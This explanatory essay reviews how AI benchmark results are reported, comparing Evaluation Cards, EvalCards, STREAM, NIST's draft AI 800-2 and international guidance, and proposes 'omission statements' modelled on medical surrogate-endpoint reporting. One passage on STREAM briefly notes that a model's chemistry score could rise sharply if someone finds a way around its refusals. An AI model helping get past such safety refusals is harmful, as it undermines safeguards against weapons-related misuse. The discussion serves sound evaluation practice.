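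The same caution applies to the completeness figure. The median benchmark had three of its 28 fields filled in, or 10.7%. Only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a matching description from Auto-BenchmarkCards, so the median benchmark probably had none. Its developers may have written much more in their own paper. Most of the papers Bean and colleagues reviewed defined their construct. The two studies cover different sets of benchmarks, but together they suggest that some of this information exists and is hard to find when starting from the score.

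Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, so hardly anyone had checked a result by measuring it again. The single reporter was usually someone other than the model's developer. Cases where only the developer had reported were most common for agent benchmarks (15.1%) and general ones (12.5%), and rare for safety benchmarks (0.8%).

Reuel and colleagues found that scores differed by more than 5% in 7.2% of the pairs that more than one party had reported on. Among the 181 groups in which several organisations had reported the same metric, scores differed by that much in 94, or 51.9%. The first figure is presumably so much lower because many of the parties had reported different metrics, so their scores could not be compared.

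The 5% threshold is the same for every benchmark and doesn't account for chance. The erratic model from the earlier example has an 80% chance of solving any task on each attempt, so two runs of the same 100-task benchmark would differ by more than five points about a third of the time, even with identical settings. Some of the 94 disagreements may therefore be noise, but nobody can tell which ones without the settings and the number of runs.

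Reproducibility, provenance and comparability all concern how someone got a score, so the diagnosis benchmark could pass all three checks without covering urgency. Completeness is the only signal that includes known limitations, but it is also a proxy, because it measures whether someone has filled in the field rather than how good the entry is. Reuel and colleagues don't turn it into a grade or a ranking, which gives developers less reason to fill in fields just to raise the number.

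The researchers' system displays limitations prominently. Its summary view for policymakers and other non-specialists has three fixed notes on each benchmark: what it measures, its main caveat and whom it is for. If the prompting details are missing, readers see a plain sentence stating this instead of an empty field. The people interviewed liked the system, but the researchers haven't yet systematically tested whether it helps readers draw better conclusions.

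### Standards that mostly cover method

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed *model cards* in 2019 as short documents to accompany trained models. They became the most widely adopted format of this kind, and the "system cards" that AI companies now publish with new models descend from them. The model card template covers the model's basic details, evaluation results and ethical considerations, and ends with a section for caveats. It predates today's general-purpose models, and Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025) point out in *EvalCards* that it doesn't require developers to link each claimed ability to a particular benchmark, prompt and metric.

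EvalCards, a separate project from Evaluation Cards, is meant to fix this. A developer fills in one row per benchmark, giving the ability it is supposed to show, the metric, the score and the prompting method. Other fields list the languages and the types of input and output (text, images, audio) tested. The card also has space for safety results, outside risk assessments and footnotes.

The card has no field for what the benchmarks fail to cover, but readers can infer some gaps from its lists of languages and input types. If a company advertises a model for text and images and the card lists only text, the reader can see that nobody has reported a test on images. This works only when the reader already has a list to compare against. Someone who sees "Medicine: 80% exact match" has no list of the properties of good medical advice, so nothing on the card would prompt them to consider whether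 the benchmark covers urgency.

Florian Bordes and colleagues proposed another format, Eval Factsheets, in December 2025. When Reuel and colleagues compared formats, they classed it as a partial reporting framework that doesn't include data from individual evaluation runs.

*STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for benchmark results on chemical and biological weapons risks, contains the most detailed questions about method. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) drew up the checklist in consultation with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. A full report would give the number of questions, an example question and answer, the grading method and its quality checks, the exact version of the model, the uncertainty of the score, and a human baseline or a reason for not having one.

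One of its items covers the safeguards that were active during testing. Suppose a model refuses 60 of 100 chemistry questions and answers 36 of the other 40 correctly, for a score of 36%. If someone later finds a way around the refusals, it might score about 90%. A report that gives only the 36% understates what the model can do, because most of the missed questions were refusals. McCaslin and colleagues cite earlier work that found developers reporting results only from models with safeguards in place.

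STREAM has no item directly about what a test leaves out. The closest one concerns which results, if any, would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous ability. A developer who answers it carefully will have to reveal some of the test's limits. For example, a low score on a written test of laboratory methods may be good evidence that a model can't give useful advice, but a high score doesn't show that a beginner with the model's help could do the laboratory work itself, which the test doesn't include. Two other items cover what evidence would prove the report's conclusions wrong and any notable disagreements over how to interpret the results.

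Third parties can also use STREAM as a rubric to grade a company's report. Nearly all of its items give credit for including something, so a company could earn high marks with a thorough account of a poor test. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that STREAM addresses the quality of the reporting, not of the evaluation or the conclusions.

### Guidance that mentions exclusions

The clearest request for an omission statement comes from *Best Practice*, which offers advice for outside evaluators who use existing automatic tests. It was written by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union. The Network completed the document, its first piece of guidance, in July 2026, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions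 in AI measurement* (2026), a post by the British member, the AI Security Institute.

The Network tells evaluators to define precisely what they want to measure, say what the definition covers, and "acknowledge any excluded aspects". It also tells them to discuss the benchmark's limitations as a measure of the construct. Bean and colleagues' first recommendation is similar, but it was for people who build benchmarks, while this guidance comes from ten governments and institutions and is for benchmark users.

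The Network also warns that omissions can arise before anyone has written a question, because evaluators who have decided to grade automatically tend to choose constructs that a machine can score easily. The proxy can then replace the quality they cared about. For example, a program can match the name of a disease far more easily than it can judge whether a frightened patient would understand the advice. The Network therefore wants evaluators to justify the decision to grade automatically separately, and to compare the automatic marks with human judgements on a representative sample.

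The guidance requires evaluators to refer to their objectives in the final report, but the instruction to acknowledge exclusions is in the part on planning, and the document doesn't clearly say that the report must include them. It also doesn't cover how to interpret results. An evaluator could follow every step and give a hospital an 80% diagnosis score with a list of exclusions, and the hospital would have no guidance on whether that supports buying the model.

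The Network built on a longer American draft, NIST AI 800-2, which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, released in January 2026. It sets out voluntary practices for automatic benchmarks. NIST's announcement of the draft, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes three parts: choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and, most relevant here, analysing and reporting the results. According to Princeton University's comment on the draft, evaluators should consider publishing results for each question as well as totals, and should make "qualified claims". The draft also lists releasing transcripts as an emerging practice.

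A claim can be properly qualified without listing what the score omits. For example, "The model named the right disease in 80% of these written cases" is true and properly qualified. A careful reader may work out that it excludes urgent advice, but a hurried one probably won't.

NIST does not appear to have issued a final version of AI 800-2 by early December 2026. The Network's July document still links to the January draft. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), by November the centre had changed its name to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence and was asking for comments on a different draft, on how to measure the extra ability people gain from AI.

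Dhar and colleagues note that Article 55 of the EU AI Act makes model evaluations and adversarial testing mandatory for general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. An appendix to the safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice for such models requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, according to the Network. Internal validity means, roughly, that the result reflects what the model did and not a fault in the test. External validity means that the result also holds under real-world conditions.

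External validity is the requirement most likely to reveal omissions, because a developer has to compare the test with real use. But an evaluator could make the diagnosis test very realistic, with real patients' messages and follow-up questions, and still mark only the diagnosis.

The table compares the standards on both kinds of information.

| Standard | How the evaluators got the score | What the score doesn't cover |
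|---|---|---|
| Model cards (2019) | Evaluation results, with no required link from each ability to a benchmark, prompt and metric | A general section for caveats |
| STREAM (2025) | Questions, grading, model version, safeguards, uncertainty, baselines | No direct item; asks which results would rule a dangerous ability in or out |
| EvalCards (2025) | Benchmark, metric and prompting method for each ability | No direct item; lists the languages and input types tested |
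| NIST AI 800-2 draft (2026) | Test settings, uncertainty, results per question, possibly transcripts | Qualified claims |
| Evaluation Cards (2026) | Settings, who reported the score, differences between reports | Fields for intended uses and known limitations |
| International Network (2026) | Settings, uncertainty, full logs kept on file | Excluded aspects of the construct, and limitations of the benchmark |
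| EU code of practice | Internal validity and reproducibility | External validity |

### Naming the missing property in advance

A general instruction to state exclusions works only if evaluators think of the right ones. Two public comments on the NIST draft recommend naming certain properties in the guidance so that every evaluator has to consider them. NIST said it didn't plan to publish the feedback it received. The commenters released these two themselves, so they may not be typical.

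In their *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), the National Fair Housing Alliance and 17 other civil society organizations want evaluators to document whether their chosen benchmarks can detect different treatment of people in legally protected groups. The Alliance had applied the draft guidance to a real question, whether language models that recommend homes to buyers create or amplify racial bias. It concluded that the most consequential decisions came at the start, in defining what to measure, and that a well-run evaluation could still miss the most important harms.

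Unlike the missing hospital advice, this omission can't be found by marking answers one at a time. Suppose two buyers have the same budget and want three bedrooms, and they differ only in race. The model sends one to a neighbourhood with good schools and the other to a neighbourhood with poor ones. Every home it recommends is within budget and has three bedrooms, so a rule that checks only those two criteria gives both answers full marks. Adding a criterion for good schools wouldn't settle the matter, since a model might recommend the cheaper area to everyone for sound reasons. The discrimination lies in the difference between the two answers, so evaluators have to send the model matched pairs of requests and compare the answers.

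NFHA also found that people checking the raw data by hand caught invented content and faulty prompt templates that the automatic scoring had missed. The evaluation would also break if the company behind the judge model withdrew it.

The other comment, from Princeton University, recommends that reports give Rabanser and colleagues' measures of reliability and safety alongside accuracy. It also recommends that evaluators say whether a claim assumes human supervision, since an agent with 90% accuracy may be good enough to help a person who checks its work, but not to work alone. It argues that transcripts are necessary for judging safety because final accuracy scores don't reveal violations such as wrong charges and refunds.

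With a named list, even an evaluator who has never heard of housing discrimination has to answer a question about it. But each list reflects who wrote it. Housing campaigners noticed discrimination and reliability researchers noticed inconsistency, but neither comment would lead anyone to ask about the urgent advice in answer A, which doctors would have to add. A list covering every group's concerns would soon be too long for a company to complete before a release, and evaluators might fill it in carelessly. NFHA would apply stricter requirements only to high-stakes fields such as housing, lending and healthcare, which seems more workable than one list for everything.

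### Three models' published evaluations

Dhar and colleagues tried to fill in an EvalCard for each of three models from public documents alone. They searched technical reports, model cards, company blogs and developer pages.

OLMo 2 is an open model with unusually full documentation, but finding out which metric a score used often required looking up other papers. Its developers reported safety only as an average over six datasets (80.6), which could hide a very low score on one of them.

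Alibaba said in its release blog for Qwen3 that it had trained the model on 119 languages, but didn't clearly identify which languages it had tested. Dhar and colleagues checked the benchmarks one at a time and counted 63 languages. The blog and the model's download page also mentioned abilities such as creative writing and role-play without clearly linking them to any test. The researchers found no specific safety evaluations in the documents they examined for this model.

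Google's documentation for Gemini Flash 2.0 listed languages the model was "trained to work on" but did not state whether anyone had measured its performance in them. The release blog described a review by the company's safety committee but gave neither the committee's findings nor the benchmarks behind them.

In all these cases the developers made broader claims than their reported tests covered, and a reader needed hours to find out how much broader. Even then, the reader can't tell whether a company never ran a missing test or ran it and didn't publish the results, because Dhar and colleagues wrote "N.A." wherever they found nothing public. A hospital would react differently if it knew that a company hadn't tested safety than if it knew that the company had tested it and was keeping the results private.

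These three models are from 2024 and 2025, and two are small, so they are weak evidence about how companies report on their newest and most capable systems. McCaslin and colleagues looked at reports on more capable models and also found that developers often omit basic details of method. For example, in its report on o3, OpenAI used an altered version of ProtocolQA, a published test on laboratory procedures. It had replaced the multiple-choice format with open-ended questions to make the test harder and more realistic. The altered test is probably better, but o3's score on it is not directly comparable with older published scores.

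### When developers have reasons to withhold details

Some information is withheld on purpose. A report on whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon might include questions and answers that would themselves help, or draw attention to a method few people had thought of. McCaslin and colleagues accept both concerns, and so does Anthropic, which has promised to publish key information about its evaluations except for sensitive details.

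Developers also keep test questions private so that models can't learn them. Scale AI worked with NIST's centre on DualChem, a set of 600 questions about chemistry with both harmless and harmful uses. Scale's head of policy told FedScoop (*Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*) that the company held the data back partly because models "overfit" to tests that circulate widely. A private test may therefore give a more trustworthy score, but fewer people can check what it measures.

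As a compromise, STREAM lets a developer leave sensitive details out of the public report if it shows them to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and prints a statement from that body. This gives the public some assurance that a qualified outsider has seen the material, but how much depends on what the outsider agreed to check. A statement that the questions exist and that the grading was accurate would not show whether the test covers the danger it is supposed to cover.

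The case for secrecy is also much stronger for the contents of a test than for its limits. A company can keep every question private and still write that all were multiple-choice, that all were in English, or that nobody did laboratory work. None of this would help someone build a weapon. There are exceptions, such as "we did not test for help with this particular toxin", which could tell an attacker where to look. The company could give such a sentence to the independent body instead, and state in the public report that the body has seen a list of untested dangers.

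## How to state what a metric leaves out

The International Network's guidance asks evaluators to acknowledge excluded aspects, but it doesn't explain how to find them or word them. An *omission statement* is the part of an evaluation report that says which relevant properties the score doesn't cover. One way to write it takes six steps:

1. Write down the claim that people will use the score to support.
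2. List the properties of the outputs that the claim depends on.
3. Mark each property as measured, partly measured or unmeasured.
4. Where there is evidence, give the direction and size of the gap between the score and the claim.
5. Name the conclusions that the score doesn't support.
6. Where it is safe, release the outputs so that other people can grade them by another rule.

An evaluator can find the properties by imagining an output that gets full marks and asking what flaw in it could still make the claim false. Answer B, which lacks the urgent advice, is a counterexample to "the model gives safe advice", so urgency goes on the list. The omission doesn't affect the claim "the model recognises common diseases". A developer who claims only that can leave urgency off the list, but should still name "safe advice" in step 5, because many readers will assume the model gives it. A property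 is partly measured if the scoring rule catches some failures and misses others, as unit tests do with bugs.

Medicine has some experience with the fourth step. Drug trials often use a *surrogate endpoint*, medicine's term for a proxy measure, such as tumour size in place of survival. According to *Surrogate endpoints in trials*, trials with a surrogate as their main outcome have overestimated health benefits by more than 40%. But this average is a poor guide to any one drug. Rosiglitazone, a diabetes drug, improved patients' blood sugar, but later trials found no improvement in cardiovascular risk and more hospital admissions for heart failure. Evidence about the particular score is therefore more useful than a general correction for overestimation.

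The fifth step is necessary because people can report a number correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. *Communication of anticancer drug benefits and related uncertainties to patients and clinicians*, an analysis of official European documents, gives the example of the cancer drug larotrectinib. Its public summary correctly gave the share of patients whose tumours shrank, but the section on why regulators had approved the drug implied that this shrinkage would relieve patients' symptoms, which is a different claim.

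### A coding score of 60%

Suppose a developer reports that its model scored 60% on SWE-bench Verified. The unqualified claim is "The model resolves 60% of real software issues." The table lists the main properties this claim depends on.

| Property | Status | Likely effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| The patch fixes the reported fault | Partly measured | Too high when tests miss a bug, too low when they reject a correct fix |
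| Other features still work | Partly measured | Too high |
| The code meets the project's standards | Unmeasured | Too high |
| The patch includes documentation and useful tests | Unmeasured | Too high |
| The code withstands attacks | Unmeasured | Too high, with no estimate for ordinary issues |
| The model can improve a patch after a reviewer comments | Unmeasured | Too low |
| The model does as well in other languages and on private code | Unmeasured | Unknown |

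The maintainers in METR's study rejected passing patches for faults in the first three rows, so the average gap of 24 points covers those rows together. It is tempting to subtract the gap and print a corrected score, but the same study supports several different corrections. Subtracting 24 points leaves 36%. Halving the score, because maintainers would reject about half the passing patches, leaves 30%. And the gap was 18 points on scikit-learn, 23 on Sphinx and 43 on pytest, so the corrected score could be anything from 42% down to 17%, depending on the project. The developer should leave the 60% alone and report the gap beside it:

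> The model attempted 500 issues from 12 open-source Python projects once each, and 60% of its patches passed hidden tests. All 500 patches are public. The tests don't check code quality, documentation or security. When METR asked maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest to review patches by four Claude models (3.5 Sonnet to Sonnet 4.5) and GPT-5, the acceptance rate, adjusted for inconsistent reviewing, averaged 24 percentage points below the test score. The gap ranged from 18 to 43 points between projects, and nobody has measured it for this model. The score doesn't show that 60% of the patches are ready to merge, or whether the model could improve them after feedback.

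Publishing the patches reveals little in this case, because the original fixes are already on GitHub. With a private benchmark, the developer could instead let an independent body regrade the outputs.

METR's study has a similar passage before the methods, listing three things METR isn't claiming: that the agents are incapable of passing a maintainer's review, that the study compares AI and humans under equal conditions, and that benchmarks have no signal or are useless for comparing models. METR had a negative result, so its list helps keep readers from being too pessimistic about AI or benchmarks. A developer reporting a 60% score mostly has to keep readers from being too optimistic. The sample statement still includes METR's point about feedback, because a reader who had just learned of the 24-point gap might otherwise become too pessimistic.

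METR's third point suggests also saying what the score is good for. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, a reporting checklist, recommends that researchers do the same when they explain a trial to participants. It recommends telling them that the trial uses a surrogate, what that means, what its advantages are (such as faster access to a treatment), and what it can't determine. For the coding score, evaluators could add a sentence saying that the tests are an easy way to compare models on the same issues.

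METR's list covers only step 5. A separate list at the end of the study covers technical limitations, such as maintainers having to work without the automatic checks their projects normally run. Neither list covers security problems, which a maintainer can miss as easily as a test can.

### Deciding which omissions matter

A score ignores more than anyone could list, including how long the patches took to write, how much electricity they used and whether their comments are polite. A defect belongs in the statement only if it would make the claim false. Developers who find the resulting list too long can also narrow the claim. For example, "The model's patches pass these projects' tests on 60% of issues" depends on very little that the tests don't measure.

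Drug regulators have shown that experts can keep a list of uncertainties to a manageable length. Cherla, Woloshin and colleagues (2025), in *New cancer drug approvals*, searched the review documents for 52 cancer drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved between 2019 and 2022. FDA reviewers had identified 213 uncertainties in the clinical trials, about four per drug, and the agency had treated half of them as important to its decision. But the reviewers were deciding whether to approve a specific drug for a specific disease. A general-purpose model has many uses, and its developer can't foresee every claim that other people will make.

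*LLMs in the Real World* (Court, Downing and Elsner, 2026) suggests borrowing another idea from medicine: documentation for AI products should distinguish on-label uses, which the developer has in mind, from off-label ones. The developer would then have to give readers a full list of omissions for the on-label uses and a plain warning that the others are untested. If there are still too many omissions, the list should start with those that are common, harmful and contrary to what a reader would assume. Most people would assume that "resolved" code is safe to run, so the omission of security should be listed before the omission of documentation.

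### Omissions that authors miss or keep to themselves

Developers can't list omissions they haven't noticed, so the best remedy is to have people who know the intended use read or try some of the outputs before anyone writes the statement. Court and colleagues visited an American emergency call centre that had begun translating text messages with a machine translation product advertised as covering 55 languages. Two of their colleagues, native speakers of Arabic and Nepali, tried it. The system could read Nepali only in the Devanagari script, but local speakers nearly always text in Latin letters. Its Arabic translation was designed for Modern Standard Arabic, which people rarely use in text messages. A developer who tested only standard written Nepali would have had no reason to list the script problem, which someone who texts in Nepali would notice within minutes.

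General lists of questions help a little. *Quick list of some ways benchmarks might be (accidentally) misleading*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, would remind an evaluator to ask whether the tasks are simpler than the real ones, or hard for people but easy for machines. It would not lead anyone to think of something as specific as Nepali script.

Outside reviewers seem to get more limitations into print. *Impact of peer review on discussion of study limitations* (Keserlioglu, Kilicoglu and ter Riet, 2019) used software to count the sentences acknowledging limitations in 446 reports of medical trials, before and after peer review. The average rose from 2.5 to 3.9 sentences per report. Of the 202 manuscripts that had mentioned no limitations, 63 mentioned at least one when published. However, the study had no comparison group, and an adjusted estimate of the increase was smaller (0.6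 sentences) and compatible with no change. A third of the published reports still mentioned no limitations. The language also became hardly any more cautious, so authors may have added a limitation without softening the claims it should have weakened. The six steps make that harder because they start from the claim.

Sometimes authors know about a weakness and leave it out. Keserlioglu and colleagues cite a survey covering ten papers in *The Lancet*, whose authors often admitted, when asked directly, to important weaknesses they had left out. Companies have stronger reasons to be selective. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of the drug company Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years before the drug left the market.

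The FDA's records make it possible to measure how many known uncertainties go unreported. Drug labels, the agency's main way of informing physicians, reported only 48% of the important uncertainties its reviewers had found. Cherla, Wagner and colleagues (2025) made the same comparison for journal articles in *Reporting of clinical trial uncertainties with new cancer drugs in journal publications*. According to a summary by Salud y Fármacos, *La ausencia de incertidumbres y limitaciones de ensayos clínicos oncológicos* (2025), the articles mentioned 22% of the important uncertainties, and for 20 of the 38 drugs that had any, they mentioned none.

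Researchers could count these omissions only because someone other than the articles' authors had written a list. In AI evaluation, an outside evaluator could likewise write its own table of properties before seeing the developer's, and the report would print both. For each property without a reported result, the developer should also have to say whether it never ran a test or kept the result private. Releasing the outputs also helps. If a developer leaves out security, for example, other people can still run attacks on the published patches.

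### Rules and boilerplate

Reporting rules appear to change what authors write, though not by much. CONSORT, introduced in 1996, is a checklist for reports of randomised trials. *The influence of CONSORT on the quality of reporting* reviewed 50 studies covering 16,222 trials and found that reporting was better on 25 of 27 measures in journals that endorsed the checklist, but only seven of the differences were statistically significant. The largest difference was that authors in endorsing journals were 81% more likely to report how they had kept the people enrolling patients from knowing which treatment the next patient would get. These studies weren't randomised, so endorsing journals may simply attract more careful authors. Also, most of the checklist covers how researchers ran the trial, which is easier to report than what they failed to measure.

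Dozens of medical journals now require authors to submit a completed checklist with the manuscript, according to *Are CONSORT checklists submitted by authors adequately reflecting what information is actually reported*, which examines whether the checklists match the papers. A statement of what a metric leaves out could easily become another formality. A loosely written rule would allow "Benchmarks may not reflect real-world performance," which is true of every benchmark.

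Most vague caveats could go unchanged into a report on a different benchmark. The writer should replace any such sentence with a named property, a number or a specific conclusion that the score doesn't support. Writers should also be allowed to write "no estimate", or the rule will encourage them to make up numbers.

### Whether readers respond

Adding a brief statement of limitations may do little to lower readers' confidence in a result. Yavchitz, Ravaud and colleagues (2014), in *Impact of adding a limitations section to abstracts of systematic reviews*, took 30 abstracts of papers that pool earlier medical studies and wrote a limitations section of one or two sentences for each. They randomly assigned 300 clinicians to read one abstract with or without its limitations section. Average confidence in the results was 4.4 out of 10 with the section and 4.6 without it. The difference could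 easily be due to chance, and a true drop of more than about 0.7 points is unlikely.

But a warning about a proxy worked in another randomised trial, by Lisa Schwartz and Steven Woloshin (summarised in Global Family Doctor's *Communicating uncertainties about prescription drugs to the public*). They asked 2,944 American adults to choose between a cholesterol drug that had only been shown to lower cholesterol and one that had been shown to reduce heart attacks. Without an explanation, 59% chose the second drug. Among people who read that improvements in a surrogate don't always lead to better outcomes for patients, 71% chose it. Adding direct advice to ask for a drug that reduces heart attacks made no further difference.

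Cherla's *Communication of information about new cancer drugs* tested even shorter warnings in 2025. Participants imagined having lung cancer and read about the benefits and risks of a drug called Zenova. One group then learned that Zenova had only been shown to shrink tumours, and that "It is unknown whether Zenova improves how patients feel or how long they live." The share of that group who would probably take it fell from 67.9% to 53.3%. The same people answered both times and no group went without a warning, so being asked twice may explain part of the fall. Across all five warnings tested, the share who felt certain that the drug would work well hardly changed (37.1% before, 34.5% after). A later trial, registered as Tundra Space's *Uncertainty About the Benefits of New Cancer Drugs and Patients' Treatment Preferences*, includes a group that gets no warning, so it should better separate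 the effect of a warning from the effect of being asked twice. It was due to finish in October 2026.

The wording probably explains some of the difference between these results. Only 2 of the 30 limitations sections that Yavchitz and colleagues wrote dealt with indirect evidence, such as a surrogate. In their published example, a review of cancer treatments that measured tumour response, both versions of the abstract already stated that the effect on survival was unknown, and the added section was about small samples and the lack of blinding. The trial is therefore better evidence that experienced readers disregard general remarks about method than that they disregard a statement that an outcome is missing. The readers also differed, since clinicians who publish trials may already discount what they read, which members of the public may not know to do.

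An omission statement should name the outcome readers care about. "Nobody checked whether the patches are secure" is more likely to affect a decision than "construct validity may be limited". The statement should also be close to the score. *PRISMA for Abstracts* notes that most people who search PubMed, the main database of medical papers, look only at titles, and that only half of searches lead to any click. Someone who copies a 60% score into a slide won't copy a paragraph from page 40, but might copy "60% passed the tests; merge rate not measured".

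All three trials are about medicine, and the two with encouraging results asked people about imaginary choices. Buyers of AI systems may behave differently, and many are never given a warning. Staff at the emergency call centre told Court and colleagues that their software supplier had given them no evaluation data. Researchers in the field commonly admit that their metrics are inadequate, but Court and colleagues think this knowledge rarely reaches people outside academia, while sellers advertise benchmark scores. Their evidence is one case study, but it suggests that a statement in a technical report does little unless the seller has to pass it on.

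### When naming a gap could backfire

If a benchmark's report says that nobody checks documentation, a developer competing for a high score may stop bothering with it. Evaluators may also feel that they have dealt with a gap by admitting it. Both are plausible given the incentives, but only an experiment could show how often either happens.

Keeping a metric's omissions secret wouldn't offer much protection. A model trained on test results gets no reward for documentation whether or not anyone points this out, and a developer who wants to exploit a public benchmark can read its scoring program. Buyers, journalists and others who would never read that program learn the most from a statement of what the metric leaves out.

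Evaluators can also make it risky to neglect unmeasured properties by announcing that reviewers will check them in a random sample of outputs, without saying which outputs. Suppose 10% of a model's 500 patches have a serious security fault. If reviewers who can recognise such faults read 50 patches chosen at random, the chance that they find none is about 1 in 200 (0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005). The next version of the statement can then report the number of faults they found instead of "unmeasured".
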